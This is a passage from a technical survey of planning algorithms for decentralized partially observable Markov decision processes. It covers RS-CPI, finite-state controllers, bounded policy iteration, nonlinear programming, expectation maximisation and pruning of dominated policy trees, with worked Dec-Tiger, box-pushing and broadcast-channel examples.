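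2. A forward pass computes how likely each combination of state, observations and memory states is at step t under the current policy.
3. For each observation and memory state that agent i might have, the planner averages Q over everything the agent cannot see: the state, and its partners' observations, memories and choices.
4. The agent's new rule picks the action and next memory state with the highest average.

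For example, suppose that at the third step of the optimal plan for Dec-Tiger, agent 1's memory state records that it heard the tiger on the left, and the agent has just heard it there again. Averaged over the tiger's position and what agent 2 has heard, the expected value of opening the right door is 11.1 and that of listening is 3.7, so the rule is to open the right door. If agent 1's two observations disagree, the expected value of opening the right door is −42.3 and that of listening is still 3.7.

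Such an update picks the best choice for every entry. It can never lower the team's value, because changing agent 1's rule at step t doesn't affect the probabilities of what happened before step t or the values of what follows each choice. RS-CPI works backwards from the last step to the first, updating the agents in a fixed order at each step, and then starts again.

An exact alternative, which Mahajan calls the designer's approach, chooses all the agents' rules for a step together. In Dec-Tiger with two memory states, each agent has four table entries per step and six choices for each entry. That gives 1,296 possible rules per agent and about 1.7 million pairs of rules for every step. RS-CPI avoids this enumeration because it can choose each of one agent's four entries separately, but it does not guarantee a global optimum.

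### Risk-seeking and conservative updates

Plain updates often stop at a poor local optimum, so RS-CPI makes two changes. The first replaces the average of an uncertain reward X with

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λX)],

where λ is a positive number. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and larger values of λ give more weight to high rewards.

This can get a team out of the trap in the two-action game from the first section. If the partner chooses A with probability 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.8 for A and −8.4 for B, so the agent picks A and the team settles for a reward of 2. With λ = 1, the values are about 1.9 for A and 3.7 for B, so the agent picks B, its partner follows, and the team earns 6. Any λ above about 0.55 has this effect.

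This optimism would lead to very bad policies if it lasted. With λ = 1, having both agents open the left door in Dec-Tiger before hearing anything appears to be worth about 19.3, although its true expected reward is −15. Sinha and colleagues therefore reduce λ steadily to 0, then use ordinary averages until the policy stops improving. The risk-seeking phase only provides a better starting point for the ordinary search.

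The second change is the conservative update, which mixes the old rule with the new one:

new rule = (1 − α) × old rule + α × best choice found.

Without mixing, every rule becomes deterministic after the first pass. The team then never reaches some combinations of state and memory, so the planner has no basis for choosing actions there. Mixing delays this by reducing the probabilities of losing actions gradually. With α = 0.1, an action that starts with probability 1/3 and loses every comparison still has probability 0.12 after ten updates.

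Sinha and colleagues tested versions without one or both of the changes, using two memory states. The table gives the values at horizon 10. The middle column shows the better of two versions that lacked the conservative update, only one of which used risk-seeking.

| Problem | Conservative update only | Better version without it | RS-CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 8.42 | −20.00 | 13.76 |
| Box pushing | 55.95 | 103.25 | 223.78 |
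| Mars rovers | 18.02 | 24.68 | 26.32 |

On box pushing, neither change helps much without the other. On Dec-Tiger, both versions without the conservative update scored exactly −2 per step at every horizon tested, which is the value of always listening. A planner could get stuck there because an agent gains nothing by storing what it heard while its later rules ignore the memory, and gains nothing by changing a later rule while the memory holds nothing useful. The agent would have to change its rules at two steps together, but each update changes the rules at only one.

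### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove that, for any fixed λ and α, the value the algorithm maximises never falls and converges to a limit. While λ is above 0, this is the risk-seeking value, so the expected reward can fall. At the limit, no agent can gain by changing only its own rule at a single time step.

This is weaker than the guarantee for JESP, which replaces an agent's entire policy at once. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 3, RS-CPI can therefore stop at the policy of always listening, but JESP cannot.

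For a fixed number of agents, each pass through the time steps takes polynomial time in the number of states and in each agent's numbers of actions, observations and memory states, and storage grows linearly with the horizon. In box pushing, with 100 states and five observations per agent, two agents with four memory states each have 40,000 combinations of state, observations and memory per step. Ten such agents would have about 10¹⁵. The convergence proof sets no polynomial limit on the number of passes. Without the conservative update, the process must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies, but there can be exponentially many of them.

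### How much does more memory help?

Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of memory states. They tuned α and the initial λ separately for each problem, and each score is the best from five random starts.

| Problem | Horizon | 1 state (reactive) | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | −31.77 | 27.63 | 31.58 | 30.69 |
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 |
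| Box pushing | 20 | 448.09 | 469.39 | 472.97 | 474.25 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,112.67 | 1,192.46 | 1,200.06 | 1,204.52 |
| Mars rovers | 20 | 50.47 | 52.36 | 50.59 | – |
| Mars rovers | 50 | 126.43 | 126.34 | 127.24 | – |

(For Mars rovers at these horizons, the main results table in the same study prints the one-state scores under the heading of two memory states.)

The second memory state makes by far the biggest difference in Dec-Tiger because it lets an agent compare two hearings. A third also helps. A fourth lowers the score at both horizons, even though the best policy with four states must be at least as good as the best with three, since an agent can always avoid entering the extra state.

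The scores can fall because the search may not find the best policy in each class. With three memory states, an agent in Dec-Tiger has six entries per step and nine choices for each, while with four it has eight entries and twelve choices for each. The larger space can contain more local optima, and five random starts may all miss the good ones. One remedy would be to start the four-state search from the three-state solution, with λ = 0. Ordinary updates never lower the expected reward, so the result would be at least 31.58 at horizon 20 and 71.64 at horizon 50.

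At horizon 50, much of RS-CPI's loss comes from its local search rather than from the limit on memory. A team with two memory states can repeat the optimal three-step plan 16 times and listen for the last two steps, which is worth 16 × 5.19 − 4, or about 79.1. RS-CPI's two-state policy is worth only 54.11, and its policies with three and four states did not reach 79.1. At horizon 20 the repeated plan is worth 27.1, slightly less than the 27.63 that RS-CPI achieved. The reactive scores also fall short of what is possible, since the alternating trick described earlier earns about −24.9 at horizon 20 and −56.0 at horizon 50.

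### Problems that need almost no memory

In box pushing, the reactive policy scores 94 per cent of the best result in the table at horizon 20 and 92 per cent at horizon 50. In Mars rovers, it scores over 99 per cent of the best result at horizon 50. Both problems have far more states than Dec-Tiger, which has two. Sinha and colleagues conclude that how much memory the agents need is an important part of a problem's difficulty, and they call for test problems that require more memory.

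A reactive policy for box pushing shows why so little memory is needed. Two robots start on opposite sides of the arena, facing each other. Each can push the small box beside it alone, but the large box in the middle needs both robots. If every move succeeds, the policy takes three steps.

1. Both robots see an empty square and move forward.
2. Each sees the other robot and turns towards the large box.
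3. Both see the large box and push it. The world then resets, and the cycle begins again.

Each robot's latest observation shows how far it has got. If the left robot's first move fails, it still sees an empty square at step 2, instead of the partner it would see if all had gone to plan. It then turns towards its small box and pushes it at step 3, which earns a smaller reward and resets the world. The step number also partly substitutes for memory, because the rule for an empty square is to move forward at step 1 but to turn left at step 2.

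In the Mars rovers problem, the state of the world records even more of the history. Two rovers move between four sites. Two sites need one rover to take a sample, and the other two need both rovers to drill at the same time. Each rover observes its position and whether either rover has already done an experiment there, so it does not have to remember which sites are finished.

Reactive policies also do well on many problems used to test learning algorithms. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained teams with and without memory on 37 scenarios, using ten random seeds per scenario. Memory brought a statistically significant improvement in 16 of them. These included all 12 combat scenarios based on the game StarCraft but none of the 16 cooking scenarios from Overcooked, although five of the cooking scenarios let the agents see everything.

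A task may need memory even if adding it does not improve performance, since the learning algorithm may have failed to use it. Tessera and colleagues suggest this explanation for Hanabi, where memory brought no significant gain although the game is a standard test of acting on partial information. Hanabi is a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must learn about them from their partners' hints.

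## Finite-state controllers of fixed size

The agent-state policies of the previous section use a separate table for each time step, which works only if there is a last step. Some teams, such as routers in a network, have no last step. Policy trees don't work for these teams either because, as *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) points out, a tree for an infinite horizon would have infinitely many nodes. An agent with a finite-state controller follows the same small set of rules at every step.

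The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, as the first section noted, and an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Getting close to the optimum is still possible in principle, because the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. In Dec-Tiger with γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the total discounted reward by less than 1.

### Nodes and probabilities

A controller has a finite set of memory nodes, one of which is the starting node. In node q, the agent takes action a with probability P(a | q). After receiving observation o, it moves to node q′ with probability P(q′ | q, a, o). A controller is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise.

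In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Amato and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid. In the first node of its controller, the robot moves up with probability 0.89 and otherwise stays still. If it stays and then sees a wall on its right, it returns to the first node with probability 0.85 and moves to the second with probability 0.15. A controller's rules stay the same at every step, so an agent with limited memory may need such randomness to escape a low-reward loop.

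Each agent has its own controller. For two agents in nodes q₁ and q₂, the value of continuing from state s is

V(s, q₁, q₂) = Σ P(a₁ | q₁) · P(a₂ | q₂) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | a, s′) · P(q₁′ | q₁, a₁, o₁) · P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂) · V(s′, q₁′, q₂′)].

The outer sum runs over joint actions, and the inner sum over next states, joint observations and next nodes. For given controllers, this is a system of linear equations, one for each combination of a state and one node from each agent's controller.

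One of Bernstein and colleagues' test cases is small enough to solve by hand. The world has two states, which the agents cannot tell apart. In state 1, if both agents choose A, the team earns R and the world moves to state 2. In state 2, if both choose B, the team earns R and the world returns to state 1. Any other pair of actions earns −R and leaves the state unchanged.

Suppose each agent has two nodes. In node A it chooses action A and moves to node B, and in node B it chooses action B and moves back. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the equations have the following solution.

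| State | Nodes | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | 1 + 0.9 × V(2, B, B) | 10 |
| 2 | B, B | 1 + 0.9 × V(1, A, A) | 10 |
| 1 | B, B | −1 + 0.9 × V(1, A, A) | 8 |
| 2 | A, A | −1 + 0.9 × V(2, B, B) | 8 |
| Either | One in A, one in B | −1 + 0.9 × the value with the nodes swapped | −10 |

Agents that start in the same node lose at most one step, but those that start in different nodes never choose the same action and lose at every step.

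### A shared random signal

With only one node, each agent must use the same action probabilities at every step. If each tosses its own fair coin to choose between A and B, they pick the right pair a quarter of the time and lose half a point per step on average, for a total of −5. No other pair of independent one-node rules does better from both states. But if both agents see the same coin, they can both choose A on heads and B on tails. They are then right half the time, and the total rises to 0.

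A correlation device provides such a signal. It moves randomly between its own states, and every agent sees the current state and can use it when choosing an action and a next node. The signal carries no information about the world or about what the partners have observed. The planner can generate the random numbers in advance, so the agents need not communicate while acting.

The device partly makes up for a lack of memory. In this example, giving each agent a second node helps more than the shared coin, raising the total to 10. Bernstein and colleagues note that larger controllers without a device can always match smaller ones that have one.

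### Growing the controllers

Bernstein and colleagues' policy iteration was the first non-trivial algorithm to come within any chosen margin ε of the optimum for infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs. It starts from arbitrary controllers and repeats three steps.

1. It solves the linear equations to evaluate the current controllers.
2. It performs an exhaustive backup. This gives each agent a new node for every way of choosing one action and, for each observation, one existing node to move to next.
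3. It removes or improves nodes without lowering the value.

If an agent has |Q| nodes, |A| actions and |O| observations, a backup creates |A| · |Q|^|O| new nodes. In Dec-Tiger, starting from one node, successive backups create 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907 nodes. These are also the numbers of policy trees for horizons 1 to 4, because each new node is in effect the root of a tree.

After t backups, the controllers therefore include the best possible plan for the first t steps. The third step preserves this property, because Bernstein and colleagues prove that if one set of controllers is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are backed up. The algorithm can stop once the rewards beyond step t are too small to matter. For Dec-Tiger with ε = 1, this takes about 66 backups.

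In practice, it ran out of memory after two or three. Each controller began with a single node that repeated one action. The table shows the results with γ = 0.9, and its last column gives the value the team could reach by pooling its observations.

| Problem | Backups | Nodes per agent without removal | Nodes per agent after removal | Value | Value with improved nodes | Value with pooled observations |
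|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | 2,187 | 255 | −98.9 | −20 | 59.8 |
| Meeting on a 2-by-2 grid | 2 | 3,125 | 80 | 3.7 | 4.78 | 7.1 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 4,096 | 9 | 12.8 | 42.7 | 183.9 |

Removing nodes with a test for dominated policies, which the next section explains, saves a great deal of memory, but not enough. A fourth backup in Dec-Tiger would add 195,075 nodes to each agent's 255, and the planner would have to evaluate every pair. The value of −20 is also no better than always listening would achieve with a single node. The practical alternative is to choose a small number of nodes and search for the best probabilities.

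### Bounded policy iteration

Bounded policy iteration, which Bernstein and colleagues also use to improve nodes in step 3, changes one node of one agent at a time. It looks for new probabilities that would help if the agent used them for one step and then went back to its old controller. For node q₁ of agent 1, let x(a₁) be the new probability of action a₁, and let x(a₁, o₁, q₁′) be the probability of taking a₁ and then moving to q₁′ if o₁ follows. A linear programme makes ε as large as possible subject to

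V(s, q₁, q₂) + ε ≤ Σ P(a₂ | q₂) · [x(a₁) · R(s, a) + γ Σ x(a₁, o₁, q₁′) · P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | a, s′) · V(s′, q₁′, q₂′)]

for every state s and every node q₂ of the partner. The old values V are constants here, so the constraints are linear. If ε is positive, the node takes the new probabilities. The improvement is then at least as large as the programme predicts, because the agent uses the better node every time it returns to it.

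Suppose that in Dec-Tiger agent 1 always opens the left door and agent 2 always listens. The team's value is −515 if the tiger is on the left and −405 if it is on the right. If agent 1 listened once before going back to always opening the left door, these values would rise to −465.5 and −366.5. The programme therefore changes agent 1's node to listening, with ε = 38.5, the smaller of the two gains. Both agents then always listen, and the team's value becomes −20.

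If both agents always open the left door, the trap from the first section, the programme finds no improvement and the team stays at an average of −150. In the experiments, bounded backups improved on this policy only after an exhaustive backup had added other nodes.

The method can also reject good changes, because a new rule must not lower the value for any combination of state and partner node, even combinations that never occur from the actual start. Larger controllers add more of these constraints. Bernstein and colleagues ran the method 20 times for each controller size and kept the best result. The value rose with size at first, but in Dec-Tiger, and to some extent in the meeting problem, very large controllers did worse than smaller ones.

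### A nonlinear programme

Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2012), in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, which first appeared in 2007, removed both restrictions. Their method optimises all the agents' nodes together and considers only the actual starting distribution. It treats the values as unknowns alongside the probabilities:

- x(q, a) is the probability of joint action a in joint node q.
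- y(q, a, o, q′) is the probability of moving from joint node q to q′ after joint action a and joint observation o.
- z(q, s) is the value of joint node q in state s.

The programme maximises Σ b₀(s) · z(q⁰, s), where q⁰ is the joint starting node. Its main constraints are the value equations, which are nonlinear because they multiply x, y and z together. Further constraints prevent one agent's choices from depending on another agent's node or observation, since the agents would otherwise need to communicate.

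A perfect solution gives the best stochastic controllers of the chosen size, but no general solver is guaranteed to find it, and the one that Amato and colleagues used finds local optima. They compared it with bounded policy iteration on a broadcast problem in which two agents share a channel and the team earns a reward of 1 for each message that gets through. At each step, agent 1 has a message to send with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. The table gives average values from ten random starts and average times in seconds.

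| Nodes per agent | Bounded policy iteration | With a two-state device | Nonlinear programme | Time, bounded policy iteration | Time, nonlinear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.687 | 6.290 | 9.1 | under 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.068 | 7.749 | 9.1 | under 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.637 | 7.781 | 9.1 | 2 | 764 |
| 4 | 7.857 | 8.165 | 9.1 | 5 | 4,061 |

With one node per agent, the team can achieve a value of 9.1. Agent 1 always sends and agent 2 never does, so the team earns 1 at the first step, when agent 1 is sure to have a message, and an average of 0.9 at every later step. A message at every step would be worth 10, so this policy achieves at least 91 per cent of the optimum. Extra nodes add no value here but increase the running time, as the number of joint transition probabilities y rises from 100 with one node per agent to 25,600 with four.

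The methods differ more on Dec-Tiger. Bounded policy iteration never averaged above −50 with controllers of up to 22 nodes, although always listening is worth −20. The nonlinear programme found better controllers with a single node, and a two-state correlation device raised its values considerably. In another problem, where two robots collect cans, the device helped small controllers but made no difference to larger ones.

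### Expectation maximisation

Kumar and Zilberstein (2012), in *Anytime Planning for Decentralized POMDPs using Expectation Maximization*, turned the search for good probabilities into a problem of statistical estimation. They rescale every reward to lie between 0 and 1,

R̂ = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin),

and treat the result as a probability of success. Imagine that a run stops at a random step T, which has probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and that the team then succeeds with probability R̂. If L is the overall probability of success, the value of the controllers is

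V = [(Rmax − Rmin) · L + Rmin] / (1 − γ),

so maximising L also maximises V. Rewards in Dec-Tiger run from −101 to 20, which gives listening a success probability of 99/121. For a team that always listens, the formula gives (99 − 101)/0.1 = −20, as it should.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how often each combination of state and nodes occurs, and how likely success is from there. The maximisation step multiplies the old probability of each choice by a weight that reflects how much success follows from it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The controllers' value never falls, so a user can stop at any time and keep the latest ones.

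This process can also settle on a local optimum. In the two-action game from the first section, the rescaled rewards are 0.75 if both agents choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Suppose each agent chooses A with probability 0.6. The weighted probability of A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.27, and that of B is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. The new probability of A is 0.27/0.43, or about 0.63, and further updates move it towards 1, where the team earns 2 instead of the 6 it would earn if both chose B. If the agents had started from 0.5, they would have moved towards B. A choice that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, because every update multiplies the old probability.

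Kumar and Zilberstein report that their method always found better policies than bounded policy iteration and usually matched the nonlinear programme, in some cases achieving nearly twice its value. For two agents, the time the main calculation takes grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes, so it takes 16 times as long when both controllers double in size.

The expectation step is also slow because it should in principle run over infinitely many time steps. Tottori and Kobayashi (2021), in *Forward and Backward Bellman Equations Improve the Efficiency of the EM Algorithm*, calculate how many steps are enough to stop safely. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes about 65 steps when γ = 0.9 but more than 900 when γ = 0.99. Their faster version starts each expectation step from the previous result instead of from scratch. In their experiments, it converged sooner than the original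 at every problem size.

### Acting on the latest observation

The controllers described so far are Moore machines, in which the action depends only on the node. In a Mealy machine, the action also depends on the latest observation, so the agent does not need separate nodes just to react to that observation. A Mealy machine with one node is a reactive policy, whereas a Moore machine with one node cannot react to observations. The agent-state policies of the previous section are Mealy machines whose rules can also change over time.

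The difference matters in Dec-Tiger too. Suppose the agents repeat the optimal three-step plan for ever. As a Moore machine, each agent's controller needs six nodes:

- one for the first step, where the agent listens;
- two for the second step, where it listens again and remembers what it heard first;
- three for the third step, where it opens the right door, opens the left door or listens.

A Mealy machine needs only four nodes, one for each of the first two steps and two for the third to record the first sound.

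### Local optima, unknown losses and the choice of size

None of these methods guarantees the best controllers of a given size. The usual remedy is random restarts, but as in JESP, it remains uncertain whether the best result found is optimal. A best-first search by Szer and Charpillet does guarantee the best deterministic controllers of a given size, but Amato and colleagues describe it as very demanding in time and memory.

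Even the best small controller may be far from the best policy overall. For a single agent, the change in value from one round of policy iteration to the next bounds the remaining error. Bernstein and colleagues found no equivalent for teams. The value with pooled observations is a loose upper limit. In Dec-Tiger, repeating the three-step plan earns about 3.645 per cycle after discounting, for a total of 3.645/(1 − 0.9³), or about 13.45. The pooled value is 59.8, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of limited memory from that of the agents' inability to share what they hear.

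Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on the loss that limited memory causes for a single agent. The bound applies to any controller with B bits of memory, which means at most 2^B nodes. It depends on how often the agent reaches a situation where different histories call for different actions, how much loss a wrong action causes, and how well the controller can distinguish those histories using its memory and the latest observation.

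In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 at each step for naming the position of an object that moves around a ring of K places. With probability q it sees the position, and otherwise it sees only how far the object has just moved. If the sensor never fails and 2^B divides K, the smallest possible loss is exactly

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2^B/K).

With eight places, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent with two bits of memory loses 2.25 out of a possible 10, while an agent with three bits loses nothing. The result does not carry over directly to teams, because which distinctions between histories are useful also depends on the partners' controllers.

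The designer must also choose the number of nodes before knowing how many the task needs. Amato and Zilberstein, in *What's Worth Memorizing*, argue that this is hard partly because the nodes have little meaning. They suggest that the designer instead decide what the agent should remember. In Dec-Tiger, the memory could be a counter from −2 to 2 that moves one way when the agent hears the tiger on the left and the other way when the agent hears it on the right. Opening a door resets the counter to 0.

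The planner then only has to choose an action for each of the five values, so there are 3⁵ = 243 policies per agent. An unrestricted deterministic controller with five nodes has about 2.4 billion settings. A weakness of the counter is that if the partner opens a door while the agent is listening, the agent keeps its old count even though the tiger may have moved.

Controller size can also vary during planning. FANS, the sensor-network algorithm described earlier, adds nodes to the agents that seem to need them. Bernstein and colleagues' heuristic version of policy iteration grows the controllers with exhaustive backups, but keeps only nodes that are useful in a sample of likely situations, generated by assuming that the partners follow fixed, simple policies. Combined with the nonlinear programme, it produced the highest values published at the time for Dec-Tiger, the small meeting problem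 and box pushing. However, it lacks policy iteration's guarantee, and in Dec-Tiger it stopped at six nodes per agent with a policy known to be suboptimal.

Periodic controllers arrange their nodes in layers. The agent moves to the next layer at every step, returning to the first after the last. The repeated plan for Dec-Tiger has this form, with layers of one, two and three nodes. Once the actions are chosen, there are only 324 ways to connect these layers, compared with 6¹² (about 2.2 billion) ways to connect six nodes freely. Both agents also start afresh together every third step, so neither relies on a count that its partner has made out of date. The designer still has to choose the length of the cycle and the size of each layer.

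### Recurrent neural networks

Multi-agent reinforcement learning often uses recurrent neural networks to retain information from past observations. At every step, the network computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the latest observation. It then computes the action probabilities from the new hidden state. The hidden state serves the same purpose as a controller's node, and the trained weights replace the controller's probability tables.

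The designer again chooses the size in advance, but memory capacity rarely limits these networks. A hidden state of 64 numbers with 32 bits each could in principle take 2²⁰⁴⁸ values. The harder problem is learning to store the right information and to coordinate with partners who are also learning. Amato notes that methods that gradually adjust a policy toward higher reward converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions, but that no known multi-agent learning algorithm guarantees a global one.

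Measuring the resulting loss requires a problem small enough to solve almost exactly. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) built a set of maintenance problems for this purpose in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Four components wear out, and each has its own agent, which can repair it, inspect it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least k components do. For comparison, a planner called SARSOP computed a near-optimal policy for a single controller with all the information. The table gives expected costs, so lower is better.

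| Working components required | Centralised policy | Best decentralised policy | Extra cost | Best simple maintenance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.41 | 53.58 | 6.3% | 70.19 |
| 2 | 138.59 | 144.31 | 4.1% | 159.32 |
| 3 | 303.93 | 309.16 | 1.7% | 358.51 |
| 4 | 747.54 | 746.64 | none | 913.03 |

These are the best results from several algorithms. The average loss across the decentralised algorithms rose from 0.3 per cent when all four components had to work to 10.3 per cent when one was enough. Each agent only has to keep its own component working if all are essential, but if one is enough, the agents have to settle which of them will do the repairs. The best policy in that case left two components to fail and repaired each of the other two every five steps, at different times, much like a periodic controller.

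Lack of information explains only part of the loss. An algorithm whose agents saw everything but chose their actions separately cost 6.8 per cent more than the centralised policy when one component was enough. SARSOP established only that the optimal cost in that case was at least 43.67, so the true losses may be larger.

Bhustali and colleagues also gave each agent a belief about the condition of its own component, computed by Bayes' rule. The networks therefore did not have to learn what to remember, so the measured losses do not include losses from a recurrent network storing the wrong information.

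## Dynamic programming that removes dominated policies

*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) introduced a finite-horizon algorithm that restricts neither the domain nor the policies. The algorithm builds policy trees backwards from the last step and removes useless trees before building larger trees from the rest. The policy iteration of the previous section takes its test for removing unneeded controller nodes from this algorithm. Seuken and Zilberstein call it the first non-trivial algorithm to solve Dec-POMDPs optimally. A symposium paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), gives the steps, the proof and the first experiments.

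### Building longer trees from shorter ones

With one step left, a policy tree is a single action, so each agent begins with one tree per action. The exhaustive backup from the previous section then builds every tree that is one step longer, with one of the old trees under each observation. An agent with |A| actions, |O| observations and k old trees gets

|A| · k^|O|

new trees. With two actions and two observations, the numbers for horizons 1 to 4 are 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. A fifth step would bring the total to more than two billion.

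The backup also computes the team's value for every combination of new trees and every state, using the stored values of their subtrees. The algorithm then removes dominated trees before the next backup. Removing a tree also rules out every longer tree that would have contained it. For example, if six of the eight two-step trees remain, the next backup builds 2 · 6² = 72 trees instead of 128.

### The multiagent belief space

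Removing a tree is safe if the agent would never need it, whatever it believes about its situation. Because the partners' plans matter as well as the state, Hansen and colleagues define a multiagent belief as a probability distribution over combinations of a state and one remaining tree for each partner. With five states and one partner who has six trees, the distribution covers 30 combinations.

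The agents never compute these beliefs while acting. The planner uses the space of all such beliefs to decide which trees to keep. Under a belief b, agent 1's tree q₁ has the expected value

Σ b(s, q₂) · V(q₁, q₂, s),

where the sum runs over all states s and all of the partner's trees q₂. If other trees always do at least as well, whatever b is, agent 1 can do without q₁.

### The dominance test

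There are infinitely many beliefs, but one linear programme covers them all. To test a tree q, it looks for a mixture of the agent's other trees that could replace q. The mixture chooses tree q̂ with probability p(q̂). The programme makes ε as large as possible subject to

Σ p(q̂) · V(q̂, q₂, s) ≥ V(q, q₂, s) + ε for every state s and every partner tree q₂,

where the probabilities p(q̂) are non-negative and add up to 1. If the largest ε is zero or more, the mixture does at least as well as q in every combination, and the planner removes q.

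Amato, Dibangoye and Zilberstein (2009), in *Incremental Policy Generation for Finite-Horizon DEC-POMDPs*, use the dual of this linear programme to search for a belief under which q is strictly better than every alternative. The planner removes q if no such belief exists. By duality, the two versions of the test always give the same result.

The test allows ties, so it checks for what game theorists call very weak dominance. The planner must remove one tree at a time, because two trees with identical values dominate each other and would otherwise both be removed.

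### Two robots and a broken machine

Suppose a machine has a fault in its left or right motor, and two robots have one step left to deal with it. Robot 1 can repair the left motor, repair the right motor or patch both. At the same time, robot 2 hands over either a new part or a roll of tape. The table gives the team's reward.

| Robot 1's action | Fault | Robot 2 hands over the part | Robot 2 hands over the tape |
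|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the left motor | Left | 8 | 6 |
| Repair the left motor | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the right motor | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the right motor | Right | 8 | 6 |
| Patch both motors | Either | 1 | 2 |

The planner might proceed as follows.

1. It tests whether robot 2 needs the tape. The only alternative is the part, which earns 1 less if robot 1 patches both motors. The largest ε is −1, so the tape stays.
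2. It tests whether robot 1 needs to patch. Neither repair can replace patching by itself, because each earns 0 if the fault is in the other motor. But a robot that chose between the two repairs by tossing a coin would earn 4 on average with the part and 3 with the tape, wherever the fault was. Patching earns only 1 and 2. The largest ε is 1, so the planner removes patching.
3. It tests the tape again. The part is now at least as good against both of robot 1's remaining actions. The largest ε is 0, so the planner removes the tape.

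Robot 2's tape was useful only if robot 1 might patch. This is why the planner keeps rechecking each agent's policies until it can't remove any more. Game theorists call this iterated elimination of dominated strategies.

Pruning has reduced the six pairs of actions to two, and it also reduces the number of trees built in the next backup. If each robot has two possible observations, the backup builds 3 · 2² = 12 trees for robot 1 instead of 27, and two trees for robot 2 instead of eight. These longer trees can still start with patching, because it might put the machine in a better state for the next step.

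### Why an optimal joint policy remains

Suppose agent 1 follows a dominated tree q from some point on in an optimal joint policy. Replacing q with the mixture would not lower the team's expected reward, whatever the state and the partner's tree. The mixture's value is an average of the values of its trees, so at least one of them does at least as well as q in this situation. Agent 1 can follow that tree instead, which gives an optimal joint policy without q. In the example, if the fault is on the left with probability 0.7 and robot 2 hands over the part, the coin toss has an expected reward of 4 and repairing the left motor has an expected reward of 5.6.

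The same argument applies to each removal in turn, so after the last backup the remaining trees include an optimal joint policy for every possible starting distribution. The planner evaluates each combination of remaining trees from the actual starting distribution b₀ and picks the best.

The planner has to store the policy trees as well as their values. A single agent needs only the values, because it can use them to choose its next action from its current belief. Bernstein and colleagues had no equivalent method for teams. Trees with common subtrees can share storage, however.

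### When the agents have different rewards

The algorithm also works on partially observable stochastic games, in which each agent has its own reward, but with weaker guarantees. Bernstein and colleagues prove that it performs iterated elimination of very weakly dominated strategies without first listing all the game's strategies. This leaves each agent with a set of possible policies but does not determine which ones the agents should choose. The order of removal can also affect which policies remain.

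Removing a policy can hurt another agent. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 whether it goes left or right, while agent 2 earns 10 if agent 1 goes left and nothing otherwise. Both choices are equally good for agent 1, so the algorithm may remove either. If it removes "left", agent 2 earns nothing. This cannot happen in a team, because all its agents receive the same reward.

Bernstein and colleagues considered removing only trees that are strictly worse than a mixture, but this creates another problem. A policy might contain a threat to do something that would hurt both agents. If the threat works, the agent never has to carry it out, so the whole policy may be worth keeping. But the algorithm examines the threatened response by itself, as a short tree, and would remove it. They left open how to avoid this.

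### The broadcast-channel experiment

Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on the broadcast problem from the previous section. After each step, each agent gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. The table combines the tree counts that Seuken and Zilberstein list with the number of trees that each backup builds from those kept so far.

| Horizon | Trees per agent without removal | Trees built | Trees kept |
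|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 72 | 20 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 800 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | 180,000 | Out of memory |

On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the algorithm completed horizon 4, and a version that removed nothing completed horizon 3. At horizon 4, the algorithm kept less than 1 per cent of all possible trees, but this gained only one extra step. At horizon 5, the planner would have to store values for 180,000² = 32.4 billion pairs of trees in each of the five states. (Seuken and Zilberstein give the size of this backup as 2 · 300⁴, or about 16 billion, which is half the number of pairs.)

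If both agents start with a message waiting, the best pair of trees at horizon 4 earns 3.89. A fixed schedule in which agent 1 sends at steps 1, 3 and 4 and agent 2 sends at step 2 earns the same. The first two messages are certain to get through. By step 3, agent 1 has had two chances to receive a new message, each with probability 0.9, so it has one with probability 0.99. At step 4 the probability is 0.9, so the expected total is 1 + 1 + 0.99 + 0.9 = 3.89. For this start, the agents can therefore ignore their observations and each needs only one tree, but the algorithm kept 300.

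### Trees that no agent will ever need

The algorithm keeps so many trees because a tree survives if it is useful under at least one belief, even if the agent can never reach that belief. The planner works backwards, so it tests each tree without information about what the agents will have done or seen before using it. If the fault in the example were always in the left motor, the test would still keep "repair the right motor".

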